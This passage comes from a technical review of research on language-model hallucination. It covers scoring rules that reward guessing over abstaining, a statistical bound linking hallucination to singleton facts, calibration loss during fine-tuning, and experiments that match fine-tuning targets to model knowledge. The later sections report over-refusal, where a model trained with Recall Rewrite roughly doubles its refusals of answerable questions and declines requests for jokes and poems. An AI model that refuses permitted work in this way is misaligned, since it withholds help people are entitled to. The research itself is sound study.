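| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The method improves every model's score under a stated scoring rule but lowers it under ordinary accuracy scoring. A developer who tracks accuracy would therefore have a reason to drop the method.

The comparison slightly favours open rubrics. The researchers changed the method in the middle column because a model that must always answer can't abstain. Instead, the model chose the better of its two answers. The original method also raised scores under a penalty of 1 that the models weren't told about, from 5 to 28 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 21 for Grok 4, so a hidden penalty is enough to reward caution. Stating the penalty means a cautious model no longer has to lose accuracy, because it can guess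 when told that wrong answers carry no penalty.

In a second run of the SimpleQA comparison, when the prompt stated no rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, making it slightly more accurate than o4-mini, which got 20.2% right. Guessing on nearly everything raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 points and its hallucination rate by 55.9 points. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the added guesses were right.

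Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that does well under open rubrics might still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use. The right penalty also depends on the situation, since a false elevator capacity limit can do more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym. A three-way grade also has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess…".

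### Whether models follow the stated rule

A more serious problem is that a model may abstain more under such a rule without applying it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken after SFT, after preference training and at release. With Kalai and colleagues' wording and a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

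With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. In some versions, on up to 40% of questions, the model made reversals that no fixed estimate of its chances of being right could justify, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one.

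The models might have failed only because they couldn't judge how likely they were to be right. To check, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, their average score was 0.037. Even a gradual shift from abstaining to answering, centred on the right thresholds, would have scored about 0.22.

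Larger models do better. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. Without the consistency check, however, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so declining every question would have scored higher. Moon also cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

These failures don't refute the proposal. Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models might or might not follow stated thresholds, and a benchmark that exposed the failure would give developers a reason to fix it. But the failures do affect how such a benchmark should report its results. Simply naming "I abstain" as an allowed reply could cut hallucination dramatically even if the model's abstentions didn't depend on its confidence, and at high thresholds a model that refused every question could rank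 first. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

It is less clear whether training can teach a model the rule. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on target responses that depended on the stated threshold, and the model didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can train models of various sizes to work with confidence targets.

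Some evaluations have begun to penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. AA-Omniscience scores right and wrong answers the same way. This scoring amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider it arguably better than accuracy but not right for every use, and suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompt. Their 2026 paper still relies on leaderboards from June 2025 for the ten benchmarks it surveys, so it can't show whether any of them has since changed its scoring.

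## The view that fitting text well makes some false statements unavoidable

Benchmarks may reward guessing, but even a base model that has never been benchmarked produces falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason. A model that fits its training text well has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and for some kinds of fact almost all such statements are false. Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". The argument concerns questions that the model could never answer reliably, so it doesn't explain factual forgetting.

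### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a particular restaurant. People write many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well should assign probability to new ones. But nobody can work out from other sentences what a given stranger ate, so nearly all the new sentences of this kind that a model composes will be false. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rule and apply it to sums it has never seen.

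"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" (2024) assumes that the training text contains no errors, the world doesn't change, and no prompt misleads the model. It proves that even under these favourable conditions, the hallucination rate is, with high probability, at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus a term for miscalibration and some small corrections. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) derives this result from a more general one about classification.

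### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues split a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. In their Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier must decide whether each statement it sees is valid or an error. Half the time the statement is a valid one drawn from the training distribution $p$, and half the time it is an error picked at random from $E$.

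Any language model can do this job. Write $\hat p(x)$ for the probability that the model generates statement $x$, and label $x$ valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. This threshold is the probability each error would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. Let $A$ be the set of statements above the threshold, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the classifier's misclassification rate, and $\text{err}$ the probability that a statement the model generates is an error. Then

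$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|.$$

The calibration term $\delta$ compares how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output and in the training distribution.

The proof is short. The classifier can accept an error or reject a valid statement, and each kind of statement makes up half the test, so

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|} + p(\text{not } A).$$

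Every error that the classifier accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates these errors with a total probability of at least $|A \cap E|/|E|$. The rejected valid statements make up a share $p(\text{not } A)$ of the training distribution, which is at most $\delta$ more than the share of the model's output that the classifier rejects. This rejected output consists of errors and valid statements, and the valid statements contribute at most $|V|/|E|$, since none has a probability above $1/|E|$. Adding these terms gives the bound $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \leq \text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$.

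Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability is just below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date. Its only mistakes are on valid statements, and its misclassification rate is 1/2. Nothing lies above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The two valid responses are the true date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors is 2/364. The bound is therefore $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

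### Birthdays that appear once

Applying this to a whole corpus requires knowing how many birthdays are missing from it. Nobody can list them, but a method due to Alan Turing estimates their share. In a sample of statements about birthdays, the fraction about people who appear only once estimates the probability that the next statement drawn will be about someone new.

This is because all the statements, including the next one, come independently from the same source. If we add the next statement to the sample, it is as likely as any other to be the only one about its person. The chance that it concerns someone new therefore equals the expected fraction of statements in the enlarged sample that are the only one about their person, which is almost the same as the fraction in the original sample.

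Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the pretraining data, excluding cases where the text reads "I don't know". This rate estimates how much is missing from the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, then about 20% of birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. A calibrated base model still produces dates for them, and almost all of those dates are wrong, so it should err on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The errors need not fall on the singletons themselves, since the model may have memorised those.

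The exact bound for arbitrary facts, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where sr is the singleton rate, $N$ the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to prompt $c$. With a million examples, the term containing $N$ takes 11.8 points off the bound, and with a billion it takes off 0.5. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the error rate is therefore at least 19% minus $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so no one could raise the bound by much.

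### Why training keeps the calibration term small

The bound means little if $\delta$ is large. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising cross-entropy tends to make it small. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every statement in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal L(s) = \mathcal L(1) - p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr),$$

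and its derivative at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$, whose size is $\delta$. If statements in $A$ make up 70% of the model's output but only 60% of the text, the derivative is 0.1, and making $s$ slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. So a model that can make this simple adjustment isn't at a minimum of the loss until $\delta$ is zero.

This is a weak form of calibration, because a model that gave every statement the same probability would also have a $\delta$ of zero, though it would have learned nothing. The argument also does not prove that any real network reaches the minimum.

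Experiments on base models mostly agree with this view. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step were not, and neither were instruction-tuned models in any style of answer. Their explanation is that a model can correct its confidence only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to reach, and it often can't do that before working through the steps.

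### How a model can escape the bound

Kalai and colleagues deny that every system must hallucinate. They describe one that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never states a falsehood, but it isn't calibrated in their sense. The extreme case is a model that says "I don't know" to everything. If that response makes up 1% of the training text, $\delta$ is 0.99 and the bound is too low to require any errors. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that every computable model must hallucinate, but they count any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include abstentions.

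Poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, measure the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under those assumptions, a model that produces unseen statements hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger corpus doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing such statements. To avoid hallucinating, the model has to stop making new claims about arbitrary facts, for example by abstaining.

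The bound also assumes that the model samples its responses in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that when people write about obscure birthdays, they say "I don't know" 10% of the time. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday would give that phrase a probability of 10% and each date about 0.25%. It would name a wrong date almost 90% of the time if it sampled, but it would always abstain if it picked the most probable response. Real models can phrase an abstention in many ways, so the effect would be less clear-cut, but the example fits Wei and colleagues' finding that majority voting made their original model abstain more.

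Many familiar hallucinations fall outside the theorem because the facts aren't arbitrary or aren't rare. Most published books and articles appear in several places online, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references, and they suggest limited model capacity as one possible reason when models do. Letter-counting errors also fall outside the theorem. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 across ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, reliably counts letters. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to a poor model of the task rather than to missing facts.

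### The same loss on a small dataset

SFT minimises the same loss as pretraining, but the singleton bound doesn't apply to it directly, because the theorem assumes that the training examples are the only source of the facts. If every question in an SFT dataset is different, the singleton rate is 100%, and the bound would imply that a calibrated model gets nearly every new question wrong. Fine-tuned models do much better because they learned many of the answers in pretraining. Training on the examples several times doesn't change the singleton rate, since repetition adds no information about other facts.

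Supervised fine-tuning still pushes a model to match the mix of responses in its training data, so the model tends to stop answering "I don't know" when that is never a target response.

The argument for good calibration is weaker in SFT. It depends on the loss over the whole distribution that the text comes from. Pretraining uses so much text that the training loss stays close to the loss on new text, but developers often train on a small SFT dataset several times, and the training loss can then fall well below the loss on new text.

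Suppose a model correctly answers every true-or-false question in its SFT dataset and 70% of new ones, and it always gives its chosen answer a probability of 70%. Further training raises that probability to 99% without changing any of the answers.

| Probability of chosen answer | Loss on training questions | Loss on new questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 | 70% |
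| 99% | 0.01 | 1.39 | 70% |

The change lowers the training loss, which keeps falling until the target's probability reaches 1, but the loss on new questions more than doubles. The model was perfectly calibrated before and is now overconfident by 29 points, though its accuracy is the same. If the extra training also corrected a few answers, accuracy would rise while calibration got worse.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, which had already been instruction-tuned, on multiple-choice science questions in six mixtures, from all unknown examples to all known ones. Calibration tended to get worse as the share of known examples rose, both on similar questions and on other datasets. With known examples, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, and average confidence ended above 85%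 on both right and wrong answers. With unknown examples, confidence and accuracy rose together.

A remedy they tested supports this explanation. It penalizes overconfidence, but only on examples whose low loss indicates that the model has already mastered them. In Llama3-8B, this cut calibration error by 57% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning and preserved task performance. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped by confidence. Deleting a quarter of the known examples was less dependable, improving calibration on one dataset and worsening it on another.

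However, repetition can't fully explain why models stop abstaining, because "I don't know" answers disappeared after a single pass over the data in the TruthRL experiments.

### Measurements before and after fine-tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It uses the same plain prompt for both, without chat formatting.

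| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% | 6.6 → 11.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 4.3 → 24.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% | 4.0 → 11.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 6.2 → 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% | 10.3 → 22.3 |

On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1. Chat formatting added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The models had to pick an option, so higher accuracy meant fewer wrong answers. But a high probability became a less useful sign that an answer was right.

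These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they can't show how much SFT contributed. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it tested Olmo2-7B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. On TriviaQA, the model's calibration error was 16.3 points after SFT, 19.6 after preference training and 21.2 after reinforcement learning. The base model was better calibrated than all three, so SFT worsened calibration and the later stages worsened it further.

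Much of the lost information may still be recoverable. When Tan and colleagues had the base model score the finished model's answers, the calibration error on TriviaQA fell to 2.7 points. A linear map from the finished model's internal state to the base model's reduced it to 3.1 points. But on Natural Questions, using the base model only reduced the error from 44 points to 23.

Other results are more mixed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests whether a model's more confident outputs tend to be better ones, using six models fine-tuned for translation, question answering or mathematics and twelve ways of measuring confidence. Of the 216 combinations, 112 got worse after SFT and 104 got better, with 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements statistically significant. Because the test depends on how confidence ranks the outputs, a model that became overconfident by the same amount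 on every answer would keep the same score. SFT can therefore inflate confidence consistently, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, while its effect on the ranking varies from case to case. A model with inflated confidence but a good ranking could still decline the right questions if its developers set a higher confidence threshold for answering.

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the hallucination rate subtracts miscalibration, so a less calibrated model can hallucinate less, but won't necessarily do so. A model can become less calibrated by abstaining more often than its training text did, which reduces errors, or by becoming more confident in its guesses, which doesn't reduce them.

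### Adding miscalibration on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Hallucination could stay below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose.

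They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured inaccuracy as the share of wrong completions when they prompted the model for a particular fact, such as a named person's birthday, and hallucination as the share of false statements when the model wrote freely. Lower singleton rates reduced both. During ordinary SFT, inaccuracy kept falling while hallucination stayed high. Accuracy and hallucination could both be high because they were measured with different tests.

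Miao and Kearns then deliberately worsened calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times each during the last third of training. In T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, hallucination dropped by roughly 40%. Inaccuracy stayed near its level before the change, whereas it would have kept falling slowly under ordinary training. They think repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so the model generates uncertain ones less often.

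The method does not work reliably. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in basic design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start of training reduced it, by 8–10%. Doing both helped none of the models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may tend to bring up the repeated facts. A model that writes freely can avoid errors by keeping to people whose facts it has learned well, but it can't do this when a user asks for someone else's birthday.

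## The view that fine-tuning examples teach models to answer beyond their knowledge

The people who write target answers for SFT usually know things that the model doesn't. Some researchers trace hallucination to this mismatch. They argue that a model trained to imitate answers it couldn't have given itself picks up the writers' confident manner without the knowledge behind it. Unlike those who complain that models get no credit for abstaining, these researchers blame particular training examples, the ones whose answers the model didn't know before fine-tuning. If they are right, changing only those examples should change what the model does when it lacks an answer.

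### Copying someone who knows more

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, made the argument in December 2021 about behaviour cloning, which means training a system to imitate human demonstrations. SFT is behaviour cloning applied to text. In Gao's example, the demonstrator has more common sense than the model and so seldom needs to ask about everyday matters. A model that imitates this person asks just as seldom, so it has to guess when it lacks a fact that the person knew.

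Let $h$ stand for the fact that the demonstrator knew and the model doesn't. The model's best imitation gives each response $x$ the probability

$$p(x) = \sum_h p(h)\, p(x \mid h),$$

where $p(h)$ is how likely the model considers each version of the fact, and $p(x \mid h)$ is how likely a demonstrator who knew $h$ would be to write $x$. Sampling from this mixture gives the same results as picking a version of the fact at random, with probability $p(h)$, and then writing what someone who knew it would write. In effect, the model guesses the missing fact and then acts as if it had observed it.

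In an invented example, a model has to name the designer of a bridge. It gives Alder a probability of 50%, Birch 30% and Cole 20%. The demonstrators always know the answer, so they never write "probably" or "I'm not sure". The model therefore minimizes its expected loss by giving the three flat statements those same probabilities. That loss is 1.03, and it would rise to 1.54 if the model moved 40% of its probability to "I don't know". So even a model with well-calibrated beliefs about the bridge learns to state one name as a fact.

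Gao adds that nothing in the output shows that the model is guessing. Developers could in theory prevent such guessing by putting everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt, but people rely on too much unstated knowledge for that to be practical. When the model instead knows more than the demonstrator, it learns to ignore what it knows.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts from pretraining, and fine-tuning as learning a function on that graph. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on a question about the genre teaches the model to output a fact it has. But if the graph lacks the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to answer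 when it lacks the fact. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the graph contains. Schulman also predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, since those answers contain facts that the small models lack.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two things that can happen when a model is fine-tuned on an answer it doesn't know. It may memorise that question and its answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to make answers up.

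The whole argument runs like this:

1. Some SFT targets state facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining.
2. The loss pushes the model to reproduce these targets just as it does any others.
3. The model can't work out the missing facts from the prompts, so unless it memorises them, it can only lower the loss by giving the kind of answer that the demonstrators gave.
4. The model carries this habit over to new questions that it can't answer.

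Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", but only an experiment can show whether the habit carries over. The remedy of matching training targets to the model's knowledge also assumes that a model can tell whether it knows something, which Schulman thought was true at least for simple questions. A model without this ability couldn't treat unfamiliar questions differently, whatever its training data.

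One of Goldberg's readers objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights would teach it the new fact about *Solo*. It might, but the argument is about questions outside the training set.

### The "blind guess" hypothesis

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a hypothesis precise enough to test. They call a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model does badly on it when prompted with a few sample questions and answers. On familiar examples, the model's internal representations already link question and answer, so fine-tuning has something to build on. On unfamiliar ones those links are largely missing. The model can still reduce its loss on the unfamiliar examples as a group by finding the single response distribution that suits them best:

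$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target for question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P$ doesn't depend on $x_i$, so it is a "blind guess". The hypothesis is that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and uses it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

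SFT loss pushes a model to match the mix of responses in its data, so its best blind guess on unfamiliar examples is to give each answer a probability equal to its frequency among their targets. If half of those targets are the letter B and half are C, giving B and C a probability of 0.5 each yields an average loss of 0.69, while giving A, B, C and D 0.25 each yields 1.39.

Kang and colleagues tested this prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a base model, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, half of them familiar to the model and half unfamiliar. In one version of the training data, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D in both halves. In the other, the familiar examples were still even, but half of the unfamiliar examples had B as their target and half had C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar,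 the model trained on even letters moved towards 25% for each letter, and the model trained on skewed letters moved towards 50% B and 50% C. The skew contained no information about the subject of any question, so the model must have learned the preference from the unfamiliar examples.

The result fits multiple choice better than ordinary hallucination. A model that guessed blindly, ignoring the question, would sometimes answer "Who wrote this novel?" with the name of a river. Real hallucinations usually fit the question, so the model must be using at least the kind of answer required, and perhaps much more. The hypothesis is best read as describing the limiting case in which the model has no relevant knowledge. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that many real questions are partly familiar and that their account doesn't cover these.

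### Why the placement of "I don't know" matters

Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each TriviaQA question from the pretrained model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the training data, which differed only in which examples had "I don't know" as their target.

| Version of the data | Familiar examples | Unfamiliar examples | Result as test questions became less familiar |
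|---|---|---|---|
| All answered | Correct answer | Correct answer | More and more wrong answers |
| Matched to knowledge | Correct answer | "I don't know" | More and more abstentions |
| Random | Mostly or partly answered, the rest "I don't know" | Same mixture | No change in how readily the model abstained |

The random version contained as many "I don't know" targets as the matched one, so the number of abstentions in the data can't explain why one model abstained selectively and the other didn't. The versions differed in whether the phrase was the target for the questions that the model couldn't answer. Without the random version, the experiment would show only that a model abstains more after seeing the phrase in training, which the gradient of the SFT loss already implies.

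The comparison also supports Schulman's assumption about self-knowledge. The test questions were new, so the model trained on matched data couldn't have memorised which ones to decline. It must have detected something that goes with unfamiliarity and learned to respond to it with "I don't know".

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with another base model, Mistral 7B, in the 2025 version of *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They also report it for reinforcement learning and reward models.

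However, when every example in these experiments had its correct answer, the data contained unknown facts and also lacked any "I don't know" responses, and either could have caused the guessing. Separating the two would require removing the unfamiliar examples without replacing them with abstentions. The hypothesis doesn't predict what would happen in that case, because it says the model learns its blind guess from the unfamiliar examples, and there would be none.

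### Restricting the targets to what the model can recall

A typical target in instruction data is several sentences long, and the model may know most of what it states, whereas a model either knows the answer to a trivia question or doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, therefore worked with individual claims. Their training data was 3,468 opening prompts and replies from the English part of OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, on the original replies and on edited ones.

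The main method, Recall Rewrite, uses a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, to split the original reply into claims and write five differently worded questions about each claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5-mini judges whether each answer implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that implies it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

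One of the original replies stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of Qwen's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite therefore deleted a true statement, as it should, because its purpose is to match the replies to the model's knowledge, not to correct them. For Qwen, it classed 20.6% of the knowledge-dependent claims as unknown and turned 302 replies into refusals.

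Evidence Rewrite, the other new method, starts from the base model's own answer to the prompt. The base model first expands this answer so that the final reply isn't too short. GPT-4o-mini then checks each claim against Wikipedia, drops the unsupported ones and writes a reply from the rest. Becker and colleagues compared both methods with two earlier ones, FLAME and UNIT-cut. FLAME uses the base model's own answers unchecked, and UNIT-cut deletes claims from the original reply when the model gives them a low probability.

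They asked the models for descriptions of 500 people, products and other entities (WildHalu) and for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages (Biography). An automatic pipeline split each response into claims and checked them. In the table, "true claims" is the total number that the evidence supported, and "share true" leaves out refusals and claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted.

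| Model and training data | WildHalu: refusals | True claims | Share true | Biography: refusals | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original replies | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Qwen, FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Qwen, UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Qwen, Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
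| Qwen, Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| OLMo, original replies | 6 | 7,830 | 77.9% | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| OLMo, Recall Rewrite | 40 | 6,730 | 82.7% | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

Recall Rewrite gave the highest share of true claims for both models, but it also lost the most detail. Qwen refused 252 of the 500 biography requests and stated about half as many true facts. Becker and colleagues report that its combined factuality score on Biography rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but the score counts every refusal as fully accurate, so refusals alone contribute about 50 of the 76.4 points.

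Even the share of true claims makes the method look better than it is, because a model that declines to write about obscure people is left with the easier ones. A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people whom Qwen described after both kinds of training. For these people, training on the original replies produced an average of 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and Recall Rewrite produced 10.3 and 8.0. The share of true claims rose from 49% to 56%, compared with a rise from 36% to 56% in the table. Most of the table's gain on Biography therefore came from choosing when to answer. Qwen mostly chose well, since in 224 of the 252 cases it refused, the model trained on the original replies had written a biography in which fewer than 40% of the claims were true.

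UNIT-cut's results are less dramatic, but they isolate the effect of unknown facts better because the model hardly ever refused. On Biography, it stated almost exactly as many true facts as the model trained on the original replies, but made about 6,100 false claims instead of about 9,000. Removing doubtful claims from the training replies evidently led the model to make fewer doubtful claims.

FLAME's failure counts against the simplest form of the view, in which a model's own answers should be ideal targets. Becker and colleagues attribute the failure to the base model's own hallucinations, which mean that its answers also contain claims it doesn't know. Evidence Rewrite did better after removing the unsupported claims, which fits that explanation. But it selected claims for being true, so its success doesn't show that matching the model's knowledge caused the improvement.

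### False refusals and general ability

UnknownBench pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions with false premises (FalseQA), questions about invented concepts (NEC) and real questions with some words replaced by made-up nouns (RefuNQ). The percentages below are calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report for Qwen, first with the original replies and then with Recall Rewrite.

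| Test | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| NEC | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite made Qwen refuse more of the questions it should refuse, but also roughly doubled its needless refusals. Overall accuracy rose by 3.8 points on NEC and 2.6 on RefuNQ, and fell by 1.8 on FalseQA.

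General ability fell only slightly. Qwen's average over four benchmarks of coding, mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions went from 69.8 to 68.9. The largest drop, 3.2 points on the instruction-following test IFEval, was entirely due to refusals. The model declined 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems that need no factual knowledge, probably because its training data included some refusals of such requests.

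### Did the unknown facts cause the change?

Recall Rewrite removed unknown claims, but it also shortened some replies, put them into GPT-5-mini's words and added refusals. Length seems the least likely cause, since the typical rewritten reply kept 97% of its characters and more than a third lost no claims. The refusals are a more serious alternative explanation. When Becker and colleagues cut them from 302 to 100, Qwen refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of its claims that were true fell from 56.2% to 43.9%.

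They therefore ran another experiment in which every version of the data had the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary replies. The versions were meant to differ only in the share of known facts among the knowledge-dependent claims in those replies.

| Known facts in the replies | Claims per reply | Biographies refused | Share true, Biography | Share true, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
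| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

This serves the same purpose as Kang and colleagues' random version of the TriviaQA data. The number of refusals was the same in each version, but Qwen learned to refuse when asked about unfamiliar people only when the ordinary replies contained nothing it didn't know. The replies differed in length because the data contained fewer unknown claims to choose from. Short replies don't explain the caution, though, because the model trained on the shortest ones, which contained no known facts, was the least cautious.

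Cutting the share of known facts from half to none made almost no difference to accuracy, so the results don't support the idea that each additional unknown fact does more harm. They fit better with the view that refusals teach a model where its knowledge ends only if the rest of the training data is consistent with them. When half of the factual claims in the replies are unknown to the model, not knowing something is no longer a reliable sign that it should refuse. This evidence comes from one small model and one dataset.

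Both sets of experiments also depend on rough estimates of knowledge made from samples. Kang and colleagues classed an MMLU question as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%, so the unfamiliar group included many questions that the model would usually get right. In Becker and colleagues' data, 19% of the claims that Recall Rewrite removed were not contradicted by any answer. The method also deleted the statement that Warsaw became the capital of Poland–Lithuania in 1596 because three of Qwen's ten answers named the wrong city, although nine gave the right year. Random mistakes like these would blur the contrast between known and unknown examples, so they are more likely to hide an effect than to create one. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. Code appeared in 31% of the replies that GPT-5-mini turned into refusals but in only 14% of the others, and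 the model may have learned from such patterns as well as from gaps in its own knowledge.

### Results that would count against the view

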